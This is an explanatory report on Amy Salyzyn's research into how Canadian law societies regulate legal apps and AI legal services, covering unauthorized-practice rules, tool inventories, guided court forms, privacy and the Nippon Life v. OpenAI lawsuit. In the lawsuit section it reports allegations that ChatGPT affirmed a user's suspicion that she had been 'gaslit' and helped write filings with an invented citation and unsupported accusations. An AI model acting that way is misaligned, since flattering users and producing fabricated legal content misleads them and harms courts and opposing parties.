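# Amy Salyzyn on regulating legal technology and AI legal services for the public

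## Amy Salyzyn's work and the rules on who may provide legal services

Amy Salyzyn is an associate professor at the University of Ottawa's Faculty of Law who studies how Canada regulates lawyers and the technology that now does some of their work. Much of her research concerns how a regulator designed to license people should treat software that gives legal help. Each Canadian province has a law society that licenses and disciplines lawyers. Ontario's also licenses paralegals, who handle a narrower range of matters. A law society can prosecute anyone for the unauthorized practice of law, which means providing legal services without a licence or an exemption. Software fits this scheme badly. A program that asks a tenant ten questions and drafts a reply to an eviction notice cannot take a licensing exam, but the tenant may rely on it as she would on a paralegal.

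Since late 2021 the Law Society of Ontario has run Access to Innovation (A2I), a supervised pilot in which approved providers offer technological legal services to the public. On November 26, 2026, the Law Society's governing board extended the pilot by five years and told a committee to assess long-term options for direct-to-consumer legal services. Jacqueline So (2026) reports in *LSO Convocation greenlights 2027 budget, innovation program extension* that those options probably include changes to by-laws and legislation.

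Salyzyn studied the regulation of lawyers before turning to legal software. Her Yale doctorate examined how judges regulate the profession in common law countries, and before teaching she clerked at the Court of Appeal for Ontario and practised at a Toronto litigation firm. The University of Ottawa's *Amy Salyzyn* page lists a 2019 article she wrote with A. Woolley on law society decision-making and the public interest. In 2020 she and three co-authors published a paper on privacy practices for "direct-to-public legal apps". The broader term "direct-to-public legal tool" covers any interactive digital tool, commercial or non-profit, that people use themselves for a legal problem. In 2024 she and three colleagues evaluated online guided pathways as a way to make court forms easier to use.

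Her chapter *AI and Legal Ethics* (2021) combines the two lines of research, covering the use of legal AI by lawyers and by the public, and the law societies' mandate to prevent unauthorized practice. She also writes a regular legal ethics column for Slaw, a Canadian online legal magazine. On October 23, 2019, she gave a talk, *Legal Technology* (2019), to the Law Society of Ontario's Technology Task Force. The task force later proposed the pilot that became A2I, and the law society's board approved its report in April 2021, according to the Law Society of Ontario's *Technology Task Force* page.

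Salyzyn has advised the regulator she studies, which is relevant when weighing her views on its A2I pilot. The law society appointed her to A2I's Advisory Council in 2021. Council members are volunteers who review applications, recommend which ones to approve and help monitor the results. They have strict duties of confidentiality and must follow rules on conflicts of interest. The Law Society of Ontario's *A2I team* page listed her among ten members in November 2025; her membership since then is unconfirmed. In 2026 the law society gave her the Law Society Medal, one of its highest honours.

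### Who governs a law society

The Law Society of Ontario takes its powers from the Government of Ontario's *Law Society Act* (1990). Its governors are called benchers, and their board is called Convocation. Lawyers elect 40 benchers and paralegals elect five, while the provincial cabinet may appoint eight people who hold no licence. Lawyers and paralegals, whom the Act calls licensees, therefore fill 45 of these 53 seats. A few others sit by virtue of their office, most without a vote in Convocation. Each year the benchers choose one of their elected colleagues as treasurer, the society's head.

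Under section 4.2 of the Act, the society has a duty to protect the public interest and a duty to facilitate access to justice, meaning people's practical ability to resolve legal problems, with or without a lawyer. These duties can conflict, since a strict ban on unlicensed help protects some people from bad advice but leaves others with no advice. The same section provides a test for balancing them, under which restrictions on who may provide a service should be proportionate to the significance of their regulatory objective. However, the society's core function is to ensure that "all persons" who practise law or provide legal services meet standards of learning, competence and conduct. This is a sensible way to oversee a profession, but it gives little guidance on how to test a product.

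*The Bencher From Amazon?*, a column by another Slaw contributor, suggested that if the law society licensed technology companies as a new class of provider, self-regulation might entitle them to elect their own benchers. The columnist noted that paralegals would have objected to being regulated by elected lawyers alone. The column also described two alternatives, a separate regulator for technology providers or a narrower range of restricted work with ordinary consumer law covering the rest, but did not choose among the three. One reader replied that lawyers would scoff at Amazon judging the competence of an Amazon legal service, and asked why the public should view lawyers judging lawyers any differently. The reply has force for software, because a board of elected lawyers and paralegals would be setting the terms of entry for possible competitors.

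British Columbia's 2024 Legal Professions Act would put lawyers, notaries and paralegals under a single regulator, and elected lawyers would have less power on its board than they now hold. The province's law society accepts the single regulator but objects to the board, as Mach (2026) explained in *BC Conservatives' promise to repeal Legal Professions Act*. The law society sued, and on April 29, 2026, Chief Justice Skolrood of the BC Supreme Court dismissed the challenge, though he also held that the independence of the bar is an underlying constitutional principle, according to the Law Society of BC's *Law Society considers next steps after Legal Professions Act upheld in court*. An appeal is due in January 2027 but may never be heard, because the Conservative Party of British Columbia won a majority in October 2026 after promising to repeal the statute. The litigation has kept the Act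 from taking full effect, as Jacqueline So (2026) noted in *CBABC invites dialogue with new BC government on Legal Professions Act*.

### What counts as a legal service in Ontario

Ontario's Act has no definition of practising law beyond a reference to working as a "barrister and solicitor", which the Department of Justice Canada's *Canadian Regulatory Frameworks* treats as circular. The term that matters for software is "providing legal services". Under section 1(5), anyone who applies "legal principles and legal judgment" to the situation or aims of a particular person is providing legal services. Some activities always count:

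- advising a person about their own or someone else's legal interests, rights or responsibilities
- selecting, drafting, completing or revising a document on a person's behalf, if it concerns property, a will, a company, a bankruptcy or the custody of a child, if it is for use in a proceeding, or if it affects legal interests in any other way
- representing a person before a court, tribunal or arbitrator, which includes working out what to file, and when, where and how to file it
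- negotiating a person's legal interests, rights or responsibilities

This definition is most plainly relevant to software that drafts documents. On an ordinary reading, a program that picks the right form and fills it in from the user's answers has selected and completed a document. Whether it did so "on behalf of" the user is open to argument, because the Act exempts individuals who act for themselves, and someone who prepares her own form with a program's help may be doing that.

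The definition is broad for reasons unrelated to computers. In 1987 the Court of Appeal for Ontario held that paralegal agents were not engaged in unauthorized practice, so the legislature needed a new concept when it decided in 2006 to regulate them. The Slaw columnist's reading is that the drafters made the definition broad to include every paralegal and avoid disputes about what was regulated. Paralegal licences, however, cover only small claims, provincial offences such as traffic tickets, tribunals such as the Landlord and Tenant Board, and some less serious criminal charges. On this account, the resulting ban also covers work that neither lawyers nor paralegals actually do. England and Wales instead reserve a short list of activities to authorised providers, including appearing in court, conducting litigation and certain probate work, and anyone may do the rest.

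The Act exempts several groups from Ontario's ban: people who act for themselves, members of other regulated professions doing their normal work, employees who prepare documents for their own corporation, and trade union representatives in labour matters. The law society's by-laws add many more exemptions, which the Department of Justice Canada sets out in detail. Legal aid clinic staff, members of the provincial legislature and their designated staff, and unpaid relatives, friends and neighbours may all provide the services open to paralegals, though friends and neighbours may help no more than three times a year. Ontario has no general exemption for free help, which matters to charities that build legal tools. But the Act allows people without a licence to provide legal services to the extent that the by-laws permit, so the benchers already have part of the power to let software provide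 them.

Anyone who breaks the ban faces a fine of up to $25,000 for a first offence and up to $50,000 for each later one. A court can also make restitution to victims a condition of probation. According to its *Taking action against illegal practitioners*, the Law Society of Ontario can ask the Superior Court for an order to stop without first prosecuting, and a cease-and-desist letter is often enough. A letter may well stop a small developer, even if a court would have disagreed with it.

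### British Columbia's definition

British Columbia's rules still come from an older statute, the Government of British Columbia's *Legal Profession Act* (1998). Under the Act, the "practice of law" includes appearing as counsel, drawing up various legal documents, negotiating or settling a claim for damages, giving legal advice, and offering to do any of these things. The Act has no general test like Ontario's, but in practice its list is about as broad as Ontario's definition.

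The main difference is that the BC definition leaves out anything a non-lawyer does without a fee, gain or reward, "direct or indirect", from the person receiving the help. A charity's free tool that drafts a tenant's letter would therefore seem to fall outside the BC restriction, while the same tool in Ontario would need an exemption or a good argument that the restriction doesn't apply. A free commercial tool is harder to classify, because a company that earns money from its users' data or steers them towards a paid version may be getting an indirect reward. BC also lets people apply individually for an exemption, and applicants must describe their training, the risks to the public, and how the service would improve access to legal services. Unlike Ontario's law society, BC's has no express statutory duty to facilitate access to justice.

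Both provinces' bans apply to a "person", and some lawyers have wondered whether that word leaves a gap. In Slaw's *Who Dunnit?*, Nate Russell discussed the arrival in Canada of DoNotPay, a chatbot that helped motorists contest parking tickets. He doubted that computer code could be a "person" under the BC statute and suggested adding installing such a program to the statute's list of acts. A reader replied that courts would hold the people who put these systems into place responsible. Russell agreed about liability for damage, but noted that a regulator has only the powers its statute gives it, and that those depend on someone being "engaged in" the practice of law.

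The reader had the stronger argument about the word "person". The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Rethinking Unauthorized Practice of Law in the Age of AI* likewise argues that current AI systems cannot practise law, but that the corporations that design and deploy them are legal persons subject to regulation. Russell's worry about the word "engaged" holds up better, because a company that sells a general chatbot to millions of people, a few of whom ask it about their leases, is in a very different position from a paralegal with a client.

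### Information, advice and the reasons for the restriction

Lawyers across Canada accept that anyone may give out legal information, meaning general statements about the law. Legal advice applies the law to one person's situation, and the provinces generally reserve it to licensed professionals. A web page on how a tenant can dispute an eviction gives information, while telling a particular tenant that her landlord's notice is defective and what to file in response is advice. Some cases have always been hard to classify, and interactive software blurs the distinction further because a tool becomes more useful as it asks for more facts and fits its answer to them.

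The case for reserving legal advice for licensees rests on consumer protection. Most people cannot judge the quality of legal help when they buy it, and may learn of a mistake only after a deadline has passed or a will has failed. Licensing is meant to address this in advance. Licensees in Ontario must show competence and good character and keep their clients' affairs confidential. They are also subject to insurance requirements, which give clients harmed by negligence some prospect of compensation. A client can complain to the law society, which may investigate and suspend or revoke the licence. Customers of an unlicensed provider lack these protections, and the law society warns the public: "If you hire an illegal practitioner, you are not protected."

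That argument supports having protections, but it does not show that only a licence can supply them. Other provinces have tolerated a good deal of unlicensed work. In Alberta, independent paralegals have worked for fees without a regulator or a lawyer's supervision, and the province's law society has encouraged them in matters of low complexity and risk. A committee of Manitoba's law society acknowledged that non-lawyers were providing many legal services in technical breach of the law. According to the Department of Justice Canada, the society had left most of them alone because they were competent, did no harm and met a need that lawyers did not seem to be meeting. This is a regulator's impression of people, not a measurement of outcomes or an assessment of programs, but it carries some weight because the society had good reason to defend the lawyers' monopoly.

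There is little dispute that the public has unmet legal needs. *Law Society of Ontario approves regulatory sandbox*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, CBA National, referred to a "vast unmet need for legal services" when Ontario approved its pilot. Manitoba's law society, for example, set up a scheme to find reduced-rate family lawyers for people who earned too much to qualify for legal aid. The scheme quickly filled up, started a waiting list and then stopped taking applications.

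People disagree more about how to close the gap. Connor Bildfell, president of the Canadian Bar Association's BC branch, supports a role for regulated paralegals but argues that widening it will not do much by itself. According to So, he would put more money into family legal aid, access to technology and modern court services. Software is attractive because a program, once built, can usually serve one more person at very little cost, whereas a lawyer has a limited number of hours to sell.

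## What direct-to-public legal tools offer and what can go wrong

Low running costs help the public only if people can find a tool that suits their problem, use it correctly and get a sound result. In *Mobile and Web-based Legal Apps* (2017), McGill, Bouclin and Salyzyn searched app stores and the web to find out what Canadians could use. They listed about 60 legal apps, some for lawyers and some for the public. Most came from private developers who worked alone or in small teams. The United States already had much larger providers, such as LegalZoom, which sells wills and business documents online and had served over 3.6 million customers.

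They sorted the apps for the public into three groups:

- apps that make existing services easier to reach, such as Legal Aid Ontario's app for checking whether someone is poor enough to qualify
- apps that let people do more of the legal work themselves, by explaining an area of law, creating documents, guiding users through a process such as an uncontested divorce, or helping with legal research
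- apps that give help lawyers and paralegals don't usually offer, such as LegalSwipe, which told people their rights during a police stop and could record the encounter

### How many tools there are

Salyzyn has since kept an inventory only of tools for the public. *Direct-to-Public Digital Legal Tools in Canada* (Salyzyn and Stroud, 2023) listed 118. To qualify, a tool had to be available at the time and do more than display legal information or let people search it. It also had to claim to help someone with a legal need or a "justice problem", but it did not have to provide a legal service in the regulatory sense. The term "justice problem" comes from the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur, who uses it because many such problems have solutions other than more legal services. The inventory leaves out online tribunals and tools run by courts and governments, such as British Columbia's Online Divorce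 Assistant.

Of the 118 tools, 46% help to create documents and 42% try to answer legal questions. The most common subjects are family law, immigration, employment, business, and wills and estates. Private providers supply most of the tools, but non-profit organisations and universities supply a significant share. About 60% of the tools are completely free, 32% require payment, and the other 8% offer some services free and charge for others. Providers of free tools may still earn money from advertising or selling users' data.

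Earlier editions listed 35 tools in 2016, 88 in 2019 and 92 in 2021. Salyzyn and Stroud warn against comparing these totals directly, because they refined the criteria each time and the 2023 search found older tools that previous searches had missed. They still thought the supply was growing. The 2016 figure of 35 comes from the same research as the 2017 article's figure of about 60, and the two probably differ because the article's scope was broader. Its list includes two categories that the later inventories exclude, which are products for lawyers, such as a tool for finding criminal sentencing ranges, and research sites, such as CanLII, a free database of Canadian law.

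Legal tools for the public also disappear. By 2023, most of the Canadian ones that the 2017 article discussed were gone, including LegalSwipe. MyLawBC, a free service from Legal Aid BC, was gone too, which suggests that public backing does not guarantee survival.

The inventory is a good guide to what developers offer, but it cannot show how much the tools help people. Salyzyn and Stroud relied on providers' descriptions and did not test whether the tools worked as described or whether their output was accurate and current. They also included tools regardless of how many people used them. They knew some had many users, but others may have had almost none.

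During their review, they found no tool that appeared to use generative AI, software that composes new text in response to a request, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most tools seemed to follow fixed rules. Before finishing the report, they learned of several that did use generative AI, including Beagle+, a chatbot that the non-profit People's Law School runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The criteria would probably have excluded ChatGPT because OpenAI offers it as a general assistant. The inventory therefore does not cover cases such as a tenant asking ChatGPT about an eviction notice.

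### Why tools for the public may help more than tools for lawyers

McGill and colleagues expected more from apps for the public than from apps for lawyers. An app that speeds up a lawyer's research or billing may lower her costs, but they found no comprehensive information on whether it does, or whether clients get any of the savings. They argued that even a 20% cut in fees might not make a lawyer affordable, citing a 2015 survey in which fees for a contested divorce ranged from $6,145 to $87,974. With a 20% cut, the range would still be $4,916 to about $70,400. Lower fees also do little for people who are afraid to contact a lawyer, don't know that their problem is a legal one, or live hours from the nearest office.

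Legal tools for the public can save users most of a lawyer's fee. Thistoo, an Ontario divorce app, charged between $9.99 and $199 for help with individual steps, so some users could have completed a divorce for less than an hour with a lawyer would cost. But Thistoo handled uncontested divorces, and the largest bills come from contested ones, where forms are a small part of the work. Thistoo was among the tools that had closed by 2023.

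The 2017 article identified five opportunities, including lower cost. Apps can also explain the legal system to people who find it intimidating, and they can reach remote areas at any hour. Data from many users may reveal connections between problems. New Mexico Legal Aid, for example, found from its online intake tool that car repossessions and evictions tended to occur within three months of each other, so it began to consider advising on repossessions. Finally, law students who build apps learn how clients experience a legal problem. McGill and colleagues presented these benefits as potential because they had no reliable data on who used legal apps or what happened to those users afterwards.

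The article identified five risks: poor privacy, unequal access, the uncertain reach of unauthorized practice rules, unreliable information, and distraction from the need for affordable lawyers and courts. Unequal access weakens the case for apps most, because the people with the greatest legal needs are often the least able to use them. Some read poorly, some cannot afford a reliable internet connection, and people in prisons or psychiatric hospitals may have no access to a device. McGill and colleagues suggested that apps for social workers and other helpers might benefit people in institutions more than apps designed for those people to use themselves.

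The discussion of reliability relies on evidence from health apps, for lack of evidence on legal tools. A 2016 study found that users were confident they could judge the quality of online health information, but few took steps to verify it. A site's design and appeal influenced their trust more than its accuracy did. People with legal problems probably behave similarly, though the study did not test them.

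### Privacy

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada funded Salyzyn, Teresa Scassa, McGill and Bouclin to study the privacy risk. In October 2017 they held a workshop with app developers, privacy experts, academics and policy professionals, and they also interviewed several developers. Salyzyn summarised the work in *Developing Privacy Best Practices for Direct-to-Public Legal Apps* (Slaw, 2019), and the full paper followed in 2020.

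Their first concern was solicitor-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential, even from a court. Users may assume that privilege covers what they type into a legal app when it does not. Using some apps also reveals personal information, since a person who opens a criminal pardon app has in effect disclosed a conviction. This information has commercial value to, for instance, real estate agents who would like to know who is getting divorced.

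A developer may not know where users' data goes. Many build their apps on other companies' platforms or with their code, and those companies may collect personal information for their own purposes. Law Times' *Does solicitor-client privilege protect information shared with a legal app?* cites the team's main evidence, an American analysis of hundreds of health apps. More than 70% of those apps shared sensitive information with data aggregators without users' knowledge or consent. The researchers expected similar problems in legal apps but had no equivalent figure.

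Developers told the team that people who build legal apps rarely discuss privacy law. Small groups with tight budgets often did not know where to start, and many feared that more rules would keep newcomers out. They asked for something short, and suggested incentives such as a certification mark. Some said that the law societies' silence on legal apps discouraged innovation, because developers worried about being investigated for unauthorized practice.

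Salyzyn, Scassa and colleagues set out to draft a model privacy code for legal apps. They settled on voluntary guidance because the developers were too scattered, and their products too varied, for one code to suit them all. Their guide, *Improving Privacy Practices for Legal Apps* (2019), answers 12 basic questions and includes a checklist for developers. It concentrates on Canada's federal privacy statute for the private sector, which applies to commercial activity. A student project or a charity's app may start outside that statute and come under it later, when its makers begin to charge. Scassa advised developers to build in privacy protection at the design stage. The team only suggested a certification mark, partly because it was unclear whether a privacy regulator, a law society or someone else should run it.

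### Testing guided court forms

The best evidence that a tool for the public can work comes from *Court Form Accessibility*, in which Salyzyn, Burkell and colleagues studied the "guided pathways" of Community Legal Education Ontario (CLEO), a non-profit that explains the law to the public. A guided pathway asks a series of questions in plain language and uses the answers to complete the official court form. The pathways are free, and about 4,000 Ontarians a month used them during the pandemic, according to Law360 Canada's *Legal education organization expanding digital tools as usage more than doubles*.

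The researchers worked from the idea of functional literacy, a person's ability to use information to complete a task. Almost everyone can read the word "address", but a box with that label is confusing if it doesn't show whose address to enter. Under this approach, copying a known fact counts as an easy task and composing an explanation as a hard one. CLEO first used a scoring system of this kind to find and revise difficult questions in three of its pathways.

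The team then examined the pathway for Form 8, which people use to ask an Ontario court for a divorce, support, parenting time or a division of property. Between September 2019 and June 2020, the system recorded 1,162 new users who left the pathway through the proper exit. Of these, 927 (79.8%) completed the form, 607 of them in a single session. Of the 320 who took more than one session to finish, 284 had first stopped at the section on their legal claims. At the end of the pathway, 227 people answered at least part of a short survey. When asked what was most difficult, they most often replied "none" or "nothing".

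These figures probably make the pathway look easier than it is. The data left out anyone who closed the browser, and that group may well include the people who struggled most. The researchers acknowledge this and do not present 79.8% as a completion rate for all users.

They also asked 19 undergraduates without legal training to complete Form 8 for a fictional person while thinking aloud. Some students used the pathway and others used the ordinary fillable PDF. Several in the PDF group claimed "costs" because they thought the word meant expenses such as moving house, when it refers to the legal costs of the case. Others tried to fill in a section that a court clerk normally completes. The pathway hides that section, offers definitions, and asks for "your partner's information" where the PDF refers to the "respondent". It also splits a broad request for details into smaller questions, including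 12 on child support, and students who used it generally gave fuller answers.

Some students still had trouble with the pathway. One read its definition of prejudgment interest and still had no idea what the term meant. Others did not know how much to write about their claims, or whether what they had written was legally correct. Salyzyn and colleagues concluded that pathways can greatly reduce the complexity of court forms but cannot remove it, because choosing the facts that matter takes legal knowledge.

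That conclusion is fair, but it is only about usability. The students were not under the stress of a real separation, and the study did not follow anyone's case through court or systematically grade the finished forms. CLEO has since designed a randomised trial with McGill University and the Cyberjustice Laboratory to compare the quality of forms people complete using the pathways with those they complete using blank PDFs. It was recruiting participants in July (CLEO, 2026).

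### ChatGPT and generative AI

Generative AI can turn scattered facts into connected prose, so helping people tell their story is an obvious use for it. Salyzyn was cautious about the technology when it first reached the public, saying at a March 2023 webinar that ChatGPT could not be a "panacea" for access to justice because "lawyering is more than just generating language" (Jerome, 2023, *ChatGPT cannot be a ‘panacea’ to access to justice*). She stressed the need for emotional intelligence and, in Jerome's paraphrase, said that especially vulnerable people need a human lawyer.

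Salyzyn gave a fuller view in her Slaw column from the same period, *The ChatGPT Lawyer*. She saw promise in targeted uses, such as putting legal language into plain English. But when she asked ChatGPT for examples of judges who had mentioned popular culture, it gave her a case that did not appear to exist. She worried that many people could not tell whether a confident answer was legally correct, and that the better tools would go to those who could pay. She also warned against a "let them have bots" attitude, in which technology covers up the need for deeper reform, and noted that some people would still need full representation by a lawyer.

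Ryan Fritsch, a lawyer at the Law Commission of Ontario, shared some of these concerns at the webinar. He said that ChatGPT gives people one answer, while a search engine gives them several results to compare. It might tell a victim of domestic violence to go to the police when she first needs a shelter and a safe way to leave. But he also thought a chatbot could help many people by showing them what kind of legal problem they had. Many of them would realistically get no help from a lawyer otherwise. In a national survey that McGill and colleagues cite, only 19% of respondents had consulted a lawyer.

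Salyzyn's example of an invented case came from a 2022 model, and AI has improved so much since then that the example is weak evidence of how accurate chatbots are now. Her points about unequal tools and neglected reform do not depend on how often chatbots make mistakes.

CLEO has been testing whether newer models can safely help people write their own legal documents. Bornmann, Hills and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI*, describe a prototype called the Narrative Assistant. A pathway first assembles an affidavit, a sworn statement of facts, from the user's answers. The Narrative Assistant then rewrites the affidavit in a clearer order, compares the draft with a legal checklist, and asks about anything missing, which the user can add in her own words. It also highlights and explains each change.

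Between October 2024 and August 2025 the team ran more than 300 controlled tests, mainly on emergency motions in family law and on small claims, using hypothetical cases, some with deliberate spelling mistakes or unanswered questions. Testers scored the results for structure, accuracy, strength of argument, clarity and omissions. The AI versions were consistently clearer and more persuasive than the pathway's own drafts. The team also reviewed about 140 of the assistant's follow-up questions and judged all of them safe enough, although a few seemed slightly leading or insensitive to trauma.

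Accuracy was less satisfactory. The team states that it has "effectively eliminated hallucinations", meaning content that an AI makes up. But the assistant still sometimes left out or altered important facts, and when users gave little detail it could make untrue inferences, which are as damaging in a sworn statement as any other invention. When the team had a language model grade the drafts, it gave higher grades than the human graders did, so people still have to check the results.

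CLEO's design partly addresses Salyzyn's worry that users cannot judge what a chatbot tells them. The legal checklist supplies the law, so users only have to check the facts, which they know better than anyone. This works only if the software shows them what it has left out, and the team says the software needs to get better at detecting omissions.

CLEO tested its own prototype, with lawyers and law students closely involved. General chatbots answer legal questions without a structured interview or legal checklist, so CLEO's results cannot show how accurate those answers are or how many people rely on them. Privacy is also unresolved, because a detail such as being the only English teacher in a small town can identify someone even without a name. As of November 2025, the assistant was not open to the public, and CLEO planned to complete privacy and security assessments before releasing it.

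## Unauthorized practice rules, AI and the regulation of providers as organisations

When the Law Society of Ontario announced its pilot in 2021, it acknowledged in *Law Society to launch innovative technological legal services pilot project* that legal technology had no agreed standards of competence or ethics. The regulator did have the ban on unauthorized practice, which controls who may provide a legal service but sets no standard for a product. Salyzyn's chapter *AI and Legal Ethics*, from the same year, considers new ways to regulate AI tools that the public uses.

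### Salyzyn's case for new rules

The chapter's case for regulation starts with the harm a bad tool can do. If a program gives someone wrong information or misguides them through a legal process, they can lose money, time or even their liberty. Legal help is also a "credence good", the economists' term for something whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after they have used it. A tenant who loses an eviction hearing may never learn whether a better reply to her landlord would have saved her home.

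Salyzyn points out that users of a digital legal tool aren't owed the candour and loyalty that a lawyer owes each client. A company could therefore use "dark patterns", design tricks that manipulate people into bad decisions, to sell users services they don't need. She also raises privacy concerns, citing a large study in which 59.5% of mobile apps handled data in ways that didn't match their privacy policies. The study covered mobile apps in general, so the rate for legal tools could differ.

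These premises support some regulation, but not necessarily a ban on unlicensed providers. Salyzyn described problems with the ban in *Fingers Crossed for a Sandbox!*, a Slaw column published in April 2021, a week before the law society voted on the pilot. Citing her privacy project, she wrote that developers often fear prosecution. She added that lawyers who work with them may also face discipline under conduct rules not written with software in mind.

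Salyzyn called this chill on innovation "indefensible" because it deprives the public of useful tools. As an example of a useful tool, she cited Upsolve, a free American web app for filing for bankruptcy that had helped relieve more than US$250 million of debt since 2018. She also warned law societies that they could lose public confidence if they seemed to be protecting lawyers from competition. In other jurisdictions, governments have intervened after lawyers' regulators lost credibility.

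The evidence for the chilling effect is thin. It comes from developers, who would benefit from lighter rules, and it does not show how many tools they abandoned. The supply of tools seems to have grown anyway. Fear of prosecution probably deters charities and small developers most, because they cannot afford a dispute with a regulator. OpenAI released ChatGPT worldwide without waiting for any law society to approve it. If that is the pattern, the ban mainly holds back the more cautious providers.

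Salyzyn does not want law societies to give up enforcement. She called a blanket promise to leave innovative providers alone "a bad idea", because Ontario's law society has a mandate to regulate everyone who provides legal services and because users face real risks. She proposed "re-regulation", in which regulators would use new models for digital services instead of the methods they developed for traditional offices. The column recommended a sandbox to work out what those models should be. The chapter also discusses changes to lawyers' codes of conduct and more proactive work by law societies.

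Some lawyers objected that new providers would threaten their livelihoods. Salyzyn replied that a law society exists to serve the public, which is still a good answer. She also said that no army of "robo-lawyers" was waiting to replace human help. That was reasonable 19 months before ChatGPT's release, but it is now out of date because people use chatbots to write entire court filings. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18% of filings by Americans who represent themselves.

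### A tenant facing eviction

A simple case shows how Ontario's definition of legal services works, though Salyzyn's column does not apply the definition to particular products. Suppose an Ontario tenant receives an eviction notice with the wrong move-out date. She first reads a web guide that explains what a valid notice must contain and how a tenant can object to a defective one. This is legal information, so the guide's publisher is not providing a legal service. If the tenant recognises her own notice in the description and acts on it, she is applying the law herself, which the Act allows.

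Next the tenant tries a guided form, which asks about her notice, picks the right document and fills it in. The publisher's best defence to a charge of unauthorized practice is that she is preparing her own document. That defence is fairly strong if the program only copies her answers into boxes. It is weaker if the program compares two dates and adds a statement that the notice is invalid, because someone at the publisher has decided in advance how the law applies to every tenant with those dates. If this is a legal service, the provider is the organisation that wrote and published the form.

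Finally, she uploads the notice to a general chatbot and asks what to do. The chatbot tells her the date is wrong, recommends asking the tribunal to dismiss the landlord's application, and drafts her argument. A paralegal who did the same would clearly be providing legal services.

The provider of the legal services is harder to identify here. The AI company is the most likely candidate, since it trained the model, runs it and decides which requests it should refuse. But nobody at the company wrote a rule about eviction notices or knew about this tenant. The company can argue that it supplied a general tool, which the tenant used to act for herself. If another business had built a tenants' advice service on the same model and advertised it to people facing eviction, that business would be the more obvious provider.

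An Ontario court could probably decide the chatbot case either way, and whether the tenant got good help would not affect its decision. The web guide is the safest product for its publisher, even if it is out of date and the chatbot is right. An unpaid friend could lawfully read the notice and draft the same reply.

In Minnesota, Riehl (2024) asked in *A profession at the crossroads* whether the distinction between legal information and legal advice still makes sense. The tenant's case gives him some support, since the same sentence about a wrong date is information on a web page and advice in reply to her question. The distinction still has a basis, though, because people are more likely to rely on an answer about their own situation and less likely to look for exceptions. That is a good reason to expect more care from whoever supplies such answers, but not to assume that only a licensee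 can supply them.

The vagueness may be deliberate. Canadian Lawyer's *GenAI tools are making it trickier to navigate the line* quotes Doble, a commentator who thinks regulators like the flexibility to respond case by case. He says they drafted the rules with "charlatans" in mind, such as people who fake a licence or open a law firm without one. A vague rule is fair to charlatans because they know they are pretending to be lawyers, but it can be unfair to a charity that can't tell whether building a guided form counts as practising law.

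### The lawsuit against OpenAI

An American court may soon have to decide whether an AI company can practise law through its chatbot. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago. According to Nippon's allegations, as Kalish recounts them, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT, asked whether she had been "gaslit", and received the answer that she had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings, which included a made-up citation and unsupported accusations against one of Nippon's in-house lawyers.

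Nippon is suing OpenAI for interference with a contract, abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026). It wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and a declaration that OpenAI broke Illinois's unauthorized practice statute, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer*. In May OpenAI asked the judge to end the case. It argued that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026).

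OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that advances access to justice, but also says that it generates text by predicting words and so cannot have the knowledge or intent that interference with a contract requires. Kalish thinks OpenAI "wants to have its cake and eat it too". That is a little unfair, because a tool, such as a book of legal forms, can be useful without intending anything. Nippon replies more persuasively that the defendant is OpenAI, and that a company is responsible for its product. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI knew of the chats through its monitoring program and showed its intent in how it trained the model. Even if OpenAI is right about intent, that would not settle whether it provided a legal service.

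The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, and a ruling might depend on a point specific to Illinois. The state has a 1917 statute that bans corporations from providing legal services, which looks like the natural basis for a claim against OpenAI, but Nippon relied on an older act that bars unlicensed persons from practising. If Nippon loses, its choice of statute may be the reason. Ontario has a single ban that covers any "person", including companies, so a decision from Chicago would be of limited help there.

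Nippon is also an odd plaintiff for this kind of claim. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court described the licensing requirement as protecting the litigant against the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Dela Torre, who received the alleged legal services, is not suing. Nippon is suing over the trouble her filings caused it, which is a real harm but not the one licensing mainly exists to prevent.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the dispute as a product liability case. On this view, the design is at fault because OpenAI's system does not refuse to move from legal information to legal advice, and neither accuracy nor disclaimers can fix that. A chatbot that refused to give legal advice might have spared Nippon its costs. But it would also have sent the tenant back to the web guide when she needed someone to check her notice.

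In March 2026, the law firm Bennett Jones reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the Practice of Law* that no Canadian case had yet tested whether an AI company was practising law without authorization. Law societies seem to be studying the matter first. The Law Society of British Columbia says in *Artificial intelligence (AI) and the legal profession* that it wants the public to have more access to legal services from "trusted, AI based sources". On April 17, 2026, two consultants briefed its benchers on the risks to the public and possible regulatory responses.

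Salyzyn's review of the year for Slaw, *Legal Ethics* (2025), draws on a database of cases in which someone submitted authorities that an AI had invented. Self-represented litigants accounted for three reported Canadian cases in 2024 and 36 in 2025, while lawyers accounted for one and ten. She noted that these figures are an undercount and worried about the pressure on overworked courts and tribunals. The lawyers' cases show that a licence does not prevent this mistake, although the law society can discipline lawyers who make it.

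### Regulating the organisation

A licence covers an individual, but the quality of a service often depends on the organisation behind it. Salyzyn made this argument about law practices well before she turned to AI. In *What If We Didn't Wait?*, Salyzyn (2015) asked whether law societies should do more to promote ethical infrastructure. The term refers to the "institutional policies, procedures, structures and workplace culture" that help lawyers fulfil their ethical duties (Salyzyn, quoted in Anand's (2015) *Preface* to the same journal issue). Examples include a system that checks each new client for conflicts of interest and a firm's procedure for reviewing its bills.

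Her case for more involvement by law societies has three parts:

- there are reasons to believe that law practices could improve their ethical infrastructure
- better infrastructure would lead lawyers to meet their ethical duties more often
- law societies' current methods are not well suited to bringing this improvement about

The last point reflects the fact that law societies mostly respond to complaints about individual lawyers. A firm with a poor system for spotting conflicts of interest may therefore hear nothing from its regulator until a client has been harmed. The article's title refers to the alternative of acting before that happens.

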